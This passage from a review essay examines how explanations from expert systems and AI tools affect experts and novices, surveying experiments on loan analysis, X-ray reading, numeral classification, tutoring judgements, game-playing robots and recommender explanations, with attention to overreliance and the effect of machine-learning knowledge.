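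A field experiment supports the third reason, needing knowledge for the task. *Explanations from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* reports on 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. They used explanations more when the task required them to solve the problem together with the system.

### How much effort will people make?

Gregor and Benbasat concluded that people won't use an explanation if it takes too much effort to get. They recommended displaying explanations automatically, or putting them behind a link if automatic display would get in the user's way. They also recommended explaining the case at hand instead of giving generic information.

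Everett compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users had to call up, and concluded that even the effort of a single keystroke may affect whether someone looks at an explanation. Users who skip the explanation may then think less of the system for explaining too little.

Mao's experiment tested the effect of access by comparing two versions of a system that contained the same information. One used ordinary text, and the other used hypertext links that let users open an explanation of a concept wherever it came up. With links, both novices and experts opened more deep explanations. The hypertext group requested about 37% of its deep explanations while making a judgement, rather than as background reading. "How" explanations made up 42% of deep requests in the hypertext group, compared with about 28% in the ordinary-text group.

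The accuracy of the hypertext group's decisions also improved more. This is one of the few results from the period in which changing the explanations led to better decisions, and the change was in their location, not their content. It also means that the number of requests is a poor measure of need. Novices might rarely open a trace because it doesn't help them or because it is hard to reach.

Arnold and colleagues later tested automatic explanations on 67 novice accounting professionals during a three-day training course. The trainees used an expert system to work through six reconstructed client cases. Some saw explanations automatically, and others had to open them. The system moved to more advanced explanations as the trainees gained experience. Afterwards, the researchers compared how trainees and experts related the field's concepts to each other. Trainees who had seen explanations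 automatically were closer to the experts than those who had to open them.

That result supports automatic explanations for people who are learning a profession. It doesn't extend to experts, because none took part. Kalyuga found that redundant material does most harm when knowledgeable people can't avoid it, which is a reason to expect a different result for experts. Links to explanations may suit them better.

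### Were the novices right to agree?

Nah and Benbasat's experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether an expert system improves people's judgments or only persuades them. They recruited 27 students who had studied accounting extensively and 18 financial analysts who regularly made commercial loan decisions. Each participant first reviewed a fictional company's loan application alone and rated six aspects of its finances and management from 1 to 10. Participants then used FINALYZER in groups of three and agreed on new ratings.

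Nah and Benbasat scored the ratings by adding up how far they differed from those of six senior analysts over the six questions. The student groups differed by 4.9 points on average, and the professional groups by 6.8. The students also found the system more useful, rating it 5.5 out of 7, while the professionals rated it 4.7.

The groups differ by about 0.3 points per question on a ten-point scale. Nah and Benbasat had predicted the direction of the difference, so they used a one-sided test, and the result was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but a two-sided test would give a p-value of roughly 0.08. The study included only nine student groups and six professional ones.

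A more serious problem is that the six senior analysts who supplied the "correct" ratings had also supplied FINALYZER's knowledge, so anyone who moved towards the system's view also moved towards those ratings. The experiment can't distinguish a student who understood the analysis from one who deferred to it. And since nobody received advice that was wrong by those ratings, it couldn't detect overreliance.

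The professionals' resistance is equally hard to interpret. FINALYZER concluded that the company was accepting lower asset turnover (sales per dollar of assets) in return for higher profit margins. One professional called this "a dangerous conclusion". He accepted that turnover was low, but thought bad management might be the cause and that the margins might have some other source. Detailed explanations are supposed to make this kind of checking possible.

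Nah and Benbasat offer a less flattering interpretation, based on two theories of persuasion. According to the *elaboration likelihood model*, people can be persuaded by the content of a message (the central route) or by cues such as the source's apparent expertise (the peripheral route). Novices can be persuaded by either route, but experts are more likely to weigh the content. According to *social judgment-involvement theory*, people whose identity is tied to a subject tend to defend their existing opinions. On this view, the professionals read critically but with a bias towards their first answers.

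After the group discussion, everyone rated the company again in private. The professionals' private ratings differed from their own group's ratings by about twice as much as the students' did. This result fits a general habit of criticism better than a particular distrust of machines, because the professionals resisted their colleagues as well as the software.

If experts mainly respond to content, explanations should do more to persuade them than to persuade novices. The insolvency experiment published two years later is consistent with this. Both groups were more likely to follow the system's recommendation when explanations were available, but experts followed it more closely the more feedback explanations they used. Since the experts chose how many to open, this might partly be because those already inclined to take the system seriously read more.

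However, experts may need deep explanations rather than traces. Nah and Benbasat argue that deep explanations are more likely to change an expert's mind, because strong opinions rest on general beliefs about how a field works and a trace concerns only one case. They add that nobody had compared the two with experts. Still, Ye and Johnson's result with practising auditors is consistent with their argument, and both conflict with the design rule.

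### Decisions, ratings and learning

Dhaliwal's thesis is unusual in measuring the accuracy of people's judgements as well as their opinions. People who used more feedback explanations made more accurate judgements but didn't rate the explanations as more useful. The feedback explanations labelled "Why" were among those that improved accuracy. Greater use of feedforward explanations was associated with higher usefulness ratings but not with greater accuracy.

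These are correlations with how much people chose to read, so diligence could explain some of the improvement. But diligence alone would not easily explain why reading more feedforward explanations had no such benefit. Together with the insolvency experiment, the result is a reason not to design explanations around users' preferences. Junior staff in the insolvency experiment made more use of feedforward explanations, which people in Dhaliwal's experiment valued without making better decisions.

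Other studies found that expert systems as a whole, including their explanations, helped less skilled users more. Nah and Benbasat cite Peterson (1988), who found that accuracy improved more among inexperienced users, and Lamberti and Wallace (1990), who found that performance improved more among low-skilled users. But Dasgupta and colleagues (2000) found that an expert system did not improve the performance, satisfaction or confidence of novice groups. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the type of explanation, and novices start with more room to improve.

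An improvement may also disappear when users lose the system. Arnold and colleagues describe an experiment by McCall and colleagues (2008) in which novices with a knowledge management system did better than those working by hand, but did significantly worse than them once the researchers took the system away. Studies of trainees therefore also need to measure whether the explanations teach them to do the work themselves, because an explanation that improves today's decision might not.

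In a study summarised by Mueller and colleagues, Swinney (1995) gave 41 auditors an expert system's conclusions about whether a reserve against bad loans was adequate. Swinney was concerned that a favourable conclusion would make the auditors less sceptical, when scepticism is a large part of their job. If an experiment measured success by how often auditors agreed with the system, this loss of scepticism would count as an improvement.

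The "novices" in these experiments already knew a good deal. The junior insolvency staff were working professionals. Nah and Benbasat call their students "educated novices", comparable to entry-level financial analysts, and distinguish them from laypeople. Before they saw the system, the students' ratings were at least as close to the senior analysts' as the professionals' ratings were. The students knew the concepts and vocabulary of accounting but lacked practical experience. A small-business owner reading the same analysis of her own loan application would lack the concepts, vocabulary and experience, and might need a different explanation from either group.

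## How does knowledge of the subject matter change the effect of an AI explanation?

Unlike Nah and Benbasat's experiment, several later ones deliberately include wrong advice, and some compare people whose knowledge differs much more than that of accounting students and loan analysts. The later experiments also define "expert" in very different ways, such as by job, speed at a game, having learned a script as a child, or a high opinion of one's own skill.

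### Arrows on X-rays

Earlier work on chest X-rays gives some support to the idea that explanations help less specialised people more. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The researchers counted only the radiologists as experts because the other physicians often read X-rays but have little formal training in it.

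Each physician reviewed eight cases, each with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. In half the cases, arrows on the image pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis. A senior radiologist had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told about half the physicians that it came from an AI system.

The arrows improved the average accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7% (p = 0.04) and that of the radiologists by 3.4% (p = 0.12). The two gains are fairly close, and the researchers did not report a test of whether they differ, so these results don't establish that only the less specialised physicians benefited. The radiologists also had little room to improve. With arrows and the AI label, they were right 95% of the time, compared with 87% for the other physicians. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help radiologists a good deal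 too.

All the advice was correct, and the researchers counted physicians as accurate when they agreed with it. A physician who agreed with everything without looking at the images would have got a perfect score. The experiment shows that arrows made physicians agree with correct advice more often, but not that arrows helped them judge whether a diagnosis was sound. The physicians' confidence in their diagnoses barely changed.

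In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays but no arrows, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021, *Do as AI say*) gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency physicians correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Both groups did much worse on the cases with wrong advice. About 42% of the internal and emergency physicians got both of those cases wrong, compared with 28% of the radiologists. 17% of the internal and emergency physicians and 28% of the radiologists got both right.

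The radiologists distinguished correct advice from wrong advice better in their ratings than in their diagnoses, so a specialist can doubt advice and still follow it. They rated wrong advice about one point lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice they thought came from an AI, but the supposed source made no significant difference to their accuracy.

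Expertise therefore gives only limited protection against bad advice. Neither experiment shows whether arrows would strengthen that protection. An arrow pointing to a harmless shadow could help a radiologist spot the mistake but make it more convincing to an emergency physician.

### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

Radiologists and emergency physicians differ in career choice and time pressure as well as in their knowledge of X-rays, so it is hard to isolate the effect of that knowledge by comparing them. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) avoided this problem by changing the subject matter instead of the people. Its 96 participants, all native English speakers, judged whether an AI had correctly identified handwritten numerals. Half the numerals were the familiar Arabic ones and half were from Kannada, a language of southern India, so every participant was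 an expert on one set and a novice on the other.

To explain each classification, such as calling a numeral a 3, the AI showed three similar images from its training data that had influenced the decision. The researchers chose the items so that 43% of the AI's classifications were wrong, compared with its usual error rate of about 4%.

People recognised almost all of the AI's correct classifications of Arabic numerals and 90% of its correct classifications of Kannada numerals. The gap was much larger for its mistakes: people identified 77% of them on Arabic numerals but only 43% on Kannada numerals. They spent about 15 seconds on a mistake in either script, so they did not make up for their lack of knowledge of Kannada numerals by looking longer.

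A likely reason is that novices don't know how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one. English readers know that a 2 can have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2. Three similar examples from an unfamiliar script don't show how much variation is allowed. Ford and Keane suggest giving novices information about this variation, which would help them interpret the examples.

Everyone in the experiment saw explanations, so it can't show whether the examples made novices better or worse at spotting mistakes. Ford and Keane describe an earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues that did have a comparison group, which saw no examples. People who saw examples judged the AI's mistakes on familiar numerals to be less wrong than the comparison group did, although they still recognised them as mistakes. Examples can therefore make errors look more reasonable even to people who know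 the subject.

Participants also rated explanations of correct classifications as more helpful for Arabic numerals, where they needed the help less. Ford and Keane think people may call an explanation helpful because the task is easy. If so, a novice's low rating may reflect the difficulty of the subject rather than a fault in the explanation.

### Following an AI that is right 80% of the time

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) varied expertise, the type of explanation and whether the AI was right. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from the recruitment site Prolific to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Everyone first completed a short training module.

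Participants judged 20 examples with each of five interfaces. One interface had no AI, and the other four showed the verdict of GPT-4, a language model, either alone or with a written reason, highlighted phrases, or both. The verdict was right on 16 of the 20 examples. GPT-4 wrote the reasons when prompted to explain its decisions, so they were closer to justifications than to a full reasoning trace.

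| | Correct overall | Wrong when the AI was right | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, no AI | 69.6% | 25.1% | 51.6% | 6.7 |
| Tutors, verdict only | 70.3% | 20.6% | 66.0% | 5.9 |
| Tutors, verdict and reason | 72.6% | 15.6% | 75.0% | 10.3 |
| Non-tutors, no AI | 71.4% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 7.2 |
| Non-tutors, verdict only | 74.2% | 13.4% | 75.5% | 6.9 |
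| Non-tutors, verdict and reason | 74.8% | 11.5% | 79.7% | 11.9 |

When people see the AI's verdict, the third column measures underreliance and the fourth measures overreliance. Non-tutors followed the AI more than tutors did. They were more often wrong when the AI was wrong, but more accurate overall. A small calculation based on the tutors' results without AI shows why.

| Correct judgements per 100 | When the AI is right (80) | When the AI is wrong (20) | Total |
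|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor working alone | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Always following the AI | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Following the AI but catching the errors that a tutor working alone would catch | 80 | 10 | 90 |

A tutor who always follows the AI avoids 20 mistakes of her own but accepts 10 AI errors that she would have caught. She makes 10 fewer mistakes overall, even though she catches none of the AI's errors. If the AI were right less than about 66% of the time, and tutors' own accuracy stayed the same both on the examples it gets right and on those it gets wrong, they would do better to ignore it.

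Whether following the AI is worthwhile also depends on how much harm each error does. In this example, it stops being worthwhile if missing one of the AI's errors does more than about twice as much harm as an ordinary mistake. This could easily happen if the AI makes the same error for every user, or if its errors happen to be the dangerous ones. A hospital might therefore prefer the doctor who is right less often but catches more of the AI's mistakes.

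An expert checks the AI to reach the result in the last row of the calculation, but neither group came close. Both groups would have scored 80% by accepting every verdict, and both scored lower. They accepted some of the AI's errors that they would not have made alone, and they also rejected some of its correct answers.

Across both groups, written reasons significantly reduced underreliance but also significantly increased overreliance. For tutors, the fall in underreliance corresponds to about four more correct judgements per hundred, and the rise in overreliance to about two fewer. The reasons did not significantly change overall accuracy, and people took much longer with them. Highlighting did not significantly affect reliance, but it also slowed people down.

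The comparison between tutors and non-tutors is limited evidence about expertise, because the tutors were no better at the task without AI. They were also much younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. The tutors were more willing to overrule the AI, but the experiment doesn't show that they had good reason to. The AI was also right on the first five examples with every interface, which may have made both groups trust it more than they otherwise would have.

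### Explanations during a fast task

People in these experiments could stop to read the explanations. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations that people had to read while playing the video game Minecraft. Thirty players each built a house with a robot that could collect and craft materials but couldn't build, and the researchers timed each team.

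Each player worked with three versions of the robot. One gave no explanation. Another displayed a status line, a short phrase about what the robot was doing. The third displayed a decision tree, a diagram of the conditions the robot checks before acting, with the current path highlighted. The tree is a form of reasoning trace, the status line gives only the trace's outcome, and neither is a justification.

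All the players had at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience. After collecting the data, the researchers noticed that players' times for building the house alone fell into two clusters, so they called the 17 faster players experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished significantly faster with the status line than with the tree or no explanation, and the tree gave them no advantage over no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. They also finished faster when the display left out the robot's guess about what the player was doing.

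The novices' results fit the design rule of keeping explanations short for beginners. The experts' results contradict the other half of the rule, which is to give experts more detail, and resemble the expertise reversal effect. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already predict a cooperative robot well enough, so the display distracted them and told them little new. They also couldn't avoid the display because it was always on the screen.

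The tree did make the robot easier to understand. In a separate experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it, and the tree helped them predict the robot's next action. Players of both skill levels also thought the robot was more intelligent and a better teammate with the tree than with no explanation. A designer who measured only understanding or preference would therefore have chosen the tree for everybody, although it made nobody faster.

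The usual interpretation is that the tree overloaded the novices. The researchers inferred this mainly from building times. They also gave players the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, but did not report a significant difference in workload. The result needs repeating because the study had only 13 novices and the researchers divided the players into groups after seeing the data.

Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, ran a related experiment with Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Their agent had learned to play by trial and error, whereas Paleja and colleagues had written their robot's rules by hand. The agent chose subtasks, such as picking up an onion, and announced some of them in text or speech. The 38 participants rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out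 of 10 on average. The study had no novice group, and familiarity with video games is a looser measure of expertise than speed at the task itself.

Players without explanations scored 125 points on average, and those with explanations scored 114. The difference was in the same direction as for Minecraft experts but was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). The experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so it neither confirms the earlier result nor provides much evidence against it.

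However, players with explanations tended to improve faster, by 9.3 points per session compared with 4.6 for the others (p = 0.087). If both groups improved steadily over the four sessions, those with explanations started about 18 points behind and finished about 4 behind. Perhaps explanations are distracting at first and then help people learn how their partner behaves. But players who happen to start badly also have more room to improve, and four sessions of 80 seconds are too few to show whether players with explanations would eventually have done better than the others.

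Some players in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment. Others noticed that the agent sometimes announced one action and then did another, because it reconsidered its choice at every step. An experienced player could reasonably learn to ignore these announcements. The experiment therefore tested explanations that were sometimes out of date within seconds, which is a different problem from explanations being too long.

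Clinicians' ratings also leave it unclear whether detailed explanations cause overload. In Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images with increasingly detailed AI explanations. Their ratings of mental demand didn't change significantly, but they reported more stress when the system started marking the location of a suspected tumour. Everyone got the explanations in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected both ratings.

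### People who consider themselves experts

The tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment behaved like experts but performed no better than the non-tutors. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that people's opinion of their own ability may be what matters. The experiment concerned *AI abstention*, in which a system withholds advice in some cases. The researchers analysed the decisions of 455 people on eight personal finance questions and defined experts as the 115 who rated their own financial skill highest.

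Participants answered each question, read the AI's advice and could then change their answer. For about half of them, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six questions, while the rest received advice every time. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two questions, where everyone received advice.

Among self-rated experts, acceptance was 38.2% if the AI had always given advice and 53.3% if it had sometimes stayed silent. Among the others, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the researchers found no such difference when they measured skill by the accuracy of people's first answers instead of by self-rating.

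Abstention seems to have kept the experts from losing interest. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance under constant advice fell from 57% early in the experiment to 41% later on, while with abstention it rose from 61% to 67%. Experts also reported a lower mental burden with abstention, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 percentage points of the change in acceptance.

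All the advice was sound, so accepting more of it could do little harm. It wasn't always useful, though, because each question had two good answers and the AI recommended the other good answer to people who had already chosen one. In an exploratory analysis, experts' final answers were also more accurate with abstention, but the experiment can't show whether experts would have become more likely to accept bad advice.

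Every recommendation came with an explanation of the relevant financial principles, so the AI that gave less advice also gave people less to read. The experts may have tired of the recommendations, the explanations or both. The result is a reason not to assume that people who consider themselves experts will keep reading detailed advice just because they can understand it.

### What does the explanation add to the advice?

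Many of these differences between experts and novices would probably exist even if the AI gave no explanation. The table shows what researchers varied in each experiment that compared levels of expertise.

| Experiment | Who counted as more expert | Did the explanation vary? | Was some advice wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues (2021) | Radiologists | No, there was none | Yes |
| Gaube and colleagues (2023) | Radiologists | Yes, arrows or none | No |
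| Paleja and colleagues | Players who built faster alone | Yes, status line, tree or none | Not applicable, the robot acted by itself |
| Ford and Keane | The same people, on familiar numerals | No, everyone saw examples | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Trained tutors | Yes, reasons, highlights, both or none | Yes |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | The top 30% in self-rated skill | No, all advice came with one | No |

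Less expert people tend to follow the AI more. This is mainly an effect of the advice itself, since it appeared among physicians who saw no arrows and non-tutors who saw only a verdict. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reviews research with a similar pattern. In one study, the most junior readers of medical images gained most from AI, and in another, inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow its mistakes. But in the paper's own results, emergency medicine specialists gained a lot on subtle cases, so experienced doctors can need help too.

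Other reviews find a less consistent pattern. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 clinicians. Nine found that AI assistance improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, six found a larger gain for non-experts, and two found a larger gain for experts. The studies defined expertise differently and covered different tasks, so these counts don't show the size of the average difference.

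The evidence on explanations themselves is also mixed. Of 13 studies in the same review that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that they worsened it. Three studies found that explanations could be especially harmful when the AI was wrong.

Several experiments from 2026 measured the effect of an explanation separately from that of the answer, but they did not compare experts with novices. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer. After they also saw an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but they were more confident. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on the AI mainly for questions it got wrong, and overall accuracy did not change meaningfully.

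Results were more favourable in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But they didn't make people better at rejecting advice that was wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

So far, the Minecraft experiment is the best evidence that expertise changes the effect of an explanation, because each player worked both with and without explanations. The X-ray experiment with arrows is weaker evidence because the two groups' gains may not really differ. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, written reasons made both tutors and non-tutors agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

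In one study in Jackson and colleagues' review, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain about its recommendation. Uncertainty gives experts a reason to check the details, and they have the knowledge to do so. This suggests that the amount of detail experts get should depend on how certain the AI is, but a single result is weak support for a general rule.

Experts' preferences may not be a reliable guide to which type of explanation helps them. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) found that the type of explanation affected physicians' diagnostic performance and their trust in the AI, even when the physicians were unaware of it. Some explanations pointed to an area of the X-ray, while others gave more general reasoning and showed similar images from earlier patients. According to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*,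 132 of the 220 physicians were radiologists.

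## How does knowledge of machine learning change what people make of an explanation?

A radiologist can know a great deal about X-rays without knowing how the software that analyzes them works. *Better Together?* (2024) calls such people AI novices. They may use AI products every day but know little or nothing about machine learning, and the paper describes layered explanations that let them choose how much to read. The software's developers, who know machine learning rather than radiology, tend to design explanations for readers like themselves, which is a mistake if machine-learning expertise changes what a reader takes from an explanation.

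### Three robots in a field of lava

In *The Who in XAI* (explainable AI), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared what people with and without a background in AI made of explanations. Participants imagined being space explorers trapped in a dome, waiting for robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing at this task.

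All three robots ran the same algorithm and made the same moves. They differed only in what they displayed as they went:

- The *reasons* robot gave a justification for each move in everyday language.
- The *announcing* robot only named the move, for example "I will move right".
- The *numbers* robot displayed a row of figures with no labels.

The figures were Q-values, the robot's estimates of the future reward it can expect from taking each action now. The robot always takes the action with the highest value. Suppose the values are 1.2 for up, 3.4 for right and 0.7 for down. A reader can use them to predict that the robot will go right only if they are labelled with their actions. Even with labels, the values don't include the reason that right is better, such as a boulder rolling in from above, so like MYCIN's trace they don't justify the choice.

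One group had 96 undergraduates taking an AI course in the United States, who had already taken exams on this type of algorithm. The other had 83 workers from the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. Everyone was 25 or younger, and the groups had similar levels of education. Participants ranked the robots on five dimensions, without ties, and explained their choices in writing.

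In the table, ">" marks a statistically significant preference and "=" means that the researchers found no significant difference.

| Dimension | AI students | People without AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability of the explanation | Reasons > announcing > numbers | Reasons = announcing > numbers |
| Confidence that the robot can do its task | Reasons > announcing = numbers | Reasons = announcing > numbers |
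| Intelligence | Reasons > numbers > announcing | No differences |
| Friendliness | Reasons > announcing > numbers | Reasons > announcing > numbers |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | Reasons > announcing = numbers | Reasons = announcing > numbers |

The design rule recommends justifications for novices, but in this study the AI students liked justifications at least as much as the people without AI knowledge did. Friendliness was the only quality on which people without AI knowledge clearly preferred the robot that gave reasons to the one that just announced its actions. Many of them valued the plain announcements, which let them check that the robot was doing what it had said it would.

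The reasons robot may owe some of its popularity to its personality. It made jokes, such as "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!", and participants wrote that they felt connected to it. Its reasons were also post-hoc. The robot chose its moves using the Q-values, and a separate program generated the reasons to sound like a person thinking aloud.

### Why did people trust numbers they couldn't read?

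The AI students found the numbers robot harder to understand than the announcing robot but ranked it as more intelligent. People without AI knowledge ranked the numbers robot last on every dimension except intelligence. Ehsan and colleagues call this an unwarranted faith in numbers, since the robots behaved identically and hardly anyone knew what the figures meant.

The two groups had different reasons for it. The students took numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm, and they associated algorithms with logic and intelligence. A few worked out that the robot picked the action with the highest value, and fewer still guessed that the values had to do with reward. Many of the others assumed they could use the numbers later to predict the robot's behaviour or find out what had gone wrong. One student wrote about wanting, as an engineer, to fix things, and described numbers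 as "concrete and objective".

People without AI knowledge did not plan to use the numbers this way. Some took their confusion as evidence of the robot's ability. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". Others thought numbers must be more precise than words.

The students were partly right. If the robot walked into the lava, a developer with labelled Q-values could check whether it had overestimated the value of that move. This would locate the fault but wouldn't explain how the robot arrived at the wrong estimate. The students were wrong to assume that the unlabelled figures had this use, and others, before they could tell what the figures meant.

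The experiment doesn't show that either group would have relied on the robot too much, because nobody had to make a decision and participants weren't allowed to answer that the robots were equally intelligent. The groups also came from different places, so they may have differed in their general familiarity with technology as well as in their knowledge of AI. Ehsan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, training AI students on cases where the robot's numbers are wrong and showing other people that indecipherable numbers can be gibberish.

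### Do novices only feel that they understand?

The rankings of the robots measure how understandable people found an explanation, not whether they understood it. Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert compared the two in a 2021 experiment, *Visual, textual or hybrid*. Lay users preferred visual explanations to textual ones but performed significantly worse with them, while experts did better with both. Combining the two formats helped lay users understand.

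Ma (2024) cites this experiment in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of experiments completed in 2022, for the broader claim that AI novices benefit less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to have "illusory satisfaction". Szymanski's own summary is narrower. In a follow-up study, *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, Szymanski, Conati and colleagues (2023) report that lay users can misinterpret certain complex explanations and still prefer them to simpler ones, because of cognitive biases.

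The two versions differ in two important ways. Preference is different from satisfaction, since a person can prefer a chart to a paragraph and be satisfied with neither. "Lay user" is also narrower than "AI novice", because the follow-up study divides people into AI experts, domain experts and lay users, so a lay user lacks both kinds of expertise. A gap between lay users and experts could therefore come from knowledge of the subject, which also affects how well people spot an AI's mistakes, rather than from knowledge of machine learning.

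Ma also concludes that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do, but the survey's other examples give little evidence that this is true of machine-learning expertise. In one, experts were more confident in their own judgement than crowdworkers were. In another, the effect of an explanation depended on people's domain expertise in the task, which was predicting either forest cover or whether offenders would commit another crime.

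More recent findings differ on how novices feel about explanations. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices rated explanations more positively than experts did, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.082). Novices mentioned transparency and reassurance, while experts complained about missing detail. But in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (2024), students without a technical background described the explanations as legible but rather incomprehensible. Most people in every group, including domain experts and students with technical training, considered them the most difficult data visualisations they had ever seen. These novices had no illusion of understanding, perhaps because the illusion depends on an explanation looking simple enough to read, and these were obviously too hard.

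### Does adding text to a picture help?

In a follow-up, Szymanski and colleagues tested the hybrid format on 262 lay users of an app for people with chronic pain. Users recorded a flare-up and their reaction to it, and the app recommended exercises or information. The visual explanation showed the themes in the user's entry and how much each contributed to the recommendation. The textual explanation gave a reason, for example that negative emotions make pain feel worse and that mindfulness can reduce them.

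Participants strongly preferred the hybrid. Their ratings of usefulness changed, but their ratings of trust, transparency, persuasiveness and satisfaction stayed about the same. Everyone saw a single format first and the hybrid second, so the order could explain some of the preference. The ratings also don't measure whether the hybrid improved understanding, as it had in 2021.

Adding text to the visual explanation helped more than adding visuals to the text. Content as well as format may explain this, because the text gave a justification that the chart lacked. The chart showed the data behind the recommendation, but a user who didn't know that fear can intensify pain could not have learned this from a tall bar labelled "negative emotions".

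Contrary to the general pattern, people who enjoy effortful thinking tended to trust the single formats more than the hybrid. Psychologists call this trait *need for cognition*. It is separate from expertise, so a novice can have a lot of it.

### When expertise makes no difference

In *Visual or Textual*, Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) compared visual and textual explanations with the same content. Their system, CourseMapper, recommends videos and articles about concepts that a student has marked as not understood. The visual version used colour bands, word clouds and bar charts to show how closely each item matched those concepts. The textual version used sentences and percentages.

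All 54 participants tried both versions, and 46 preferred the visual one. They also trusted the system more with it (5.64 out of 7, compared with 5.28) and were slightly more satisfied (4.21 out of 5, compared with 4.01). Ratings of transparency and control didn't differ significantly.

Ain and colleagues found no sign, in any of these results, that the advantage of visuals depended on people's technical expertise or their familiarity with visualisations. They suggest that the explanations were simple enough for everyone. They had left out an explanation of how the algorithm worked, because most users of an earlier system had found it too technical or unnecessary. That explanation was where machine-learning expertise was most likely to matter.

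The study also measured expertise with only two questions, which asked people how well they thought they understood recommender systems. Its 54 participants were enough to detect a medium-sized difference between the formats, but detecting whether such a difference depends on expertise usually takes a larger sample.

The visual version also displayed the match scores immediately, while the textual version required users to press a button to see them. Users may therefore have preferred the visual version partly because it required less clicking. Ain and colleagues describe the higher trust as "appropriate", but they measured it with a general questionnaire rather than by checking whether people rejected poor recommendations.

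Thirty-six of the 54 participants considered the longest explanations, which detailed every matching phrase, unnecessary for deciding whether to watch a video. This fits the advice to keep explanations short, but the finding applied to people generally and the stakes were low.

### Experts who liked the graph but understood the text

Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024), in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, examined whether machine-learning expertise affects preference and understanding. They first interviewed 12 people about a graph that explained a book recommendation by linking readers to the books they had read. People who knew about AI followed the links to find readers with similar tastes. Those who knew less mostly ignored the links and looked for familiar authors and genres. The experts thought the graph was easy to interpret and saw no need to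 put it into words.

The researchers then redesigned the graph to focus on books instead of readers and compared it with two other explanations. One was a sentence naming books in the reader's history that resembled the recommended book. The other was a SHAP chart, a common technical format that shows how much each feature, such as genre, contributed to the recommendation. Going by their own ratings of their familiarity with AI, 23 of the 66 participants were experts, 11 were non-experts and 32 were "insiders" in between.

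The graph was the most popular design; 29 people ranked it first, and preferences didn't vary detectably with expertise. But participants scored higher on "objective understanding" with the sentence than with the graph (p = 0.046). The difference was also significant among the experts alone (p = 0.022), who found the sentence more usable too. Experts too can therefore prefer an attractive picture to a plainer explanation that serves them better. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, lay users did worse with visuals.

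However, the test of understanding favoured the sentence. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as that the system had recommended the book because it was similar to their earlier choices, which the sentence had already told them. The graph also showed how many readers the books had in common, so someone who studied it carefully could reasonably conclude that other readers' tastes mattered too. With only 11 non-experts, Delarue and colleagues also had little chance of finding a difference in that group.

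### What machine-learning expertise is good for

Machine-learning expertise most clearly helps people understand the system itself. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which 36 people with varied backgrounds used software that builds machine-learning models automatically. The explanations helped only the machine-learning experts understand how the software had learned, but participants overall still wanted more explanations.

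Expertise also lets people interpret the same figure in more detail. Ehsan and colleagues describe fieldwork in a company where business analysts judged a model good or bad by its accuracy score, while data scientists considered the types of error behind the score and distinguished false alarms from missed cases. Whether a disease-screening system is safe to use could depend on that distinction.

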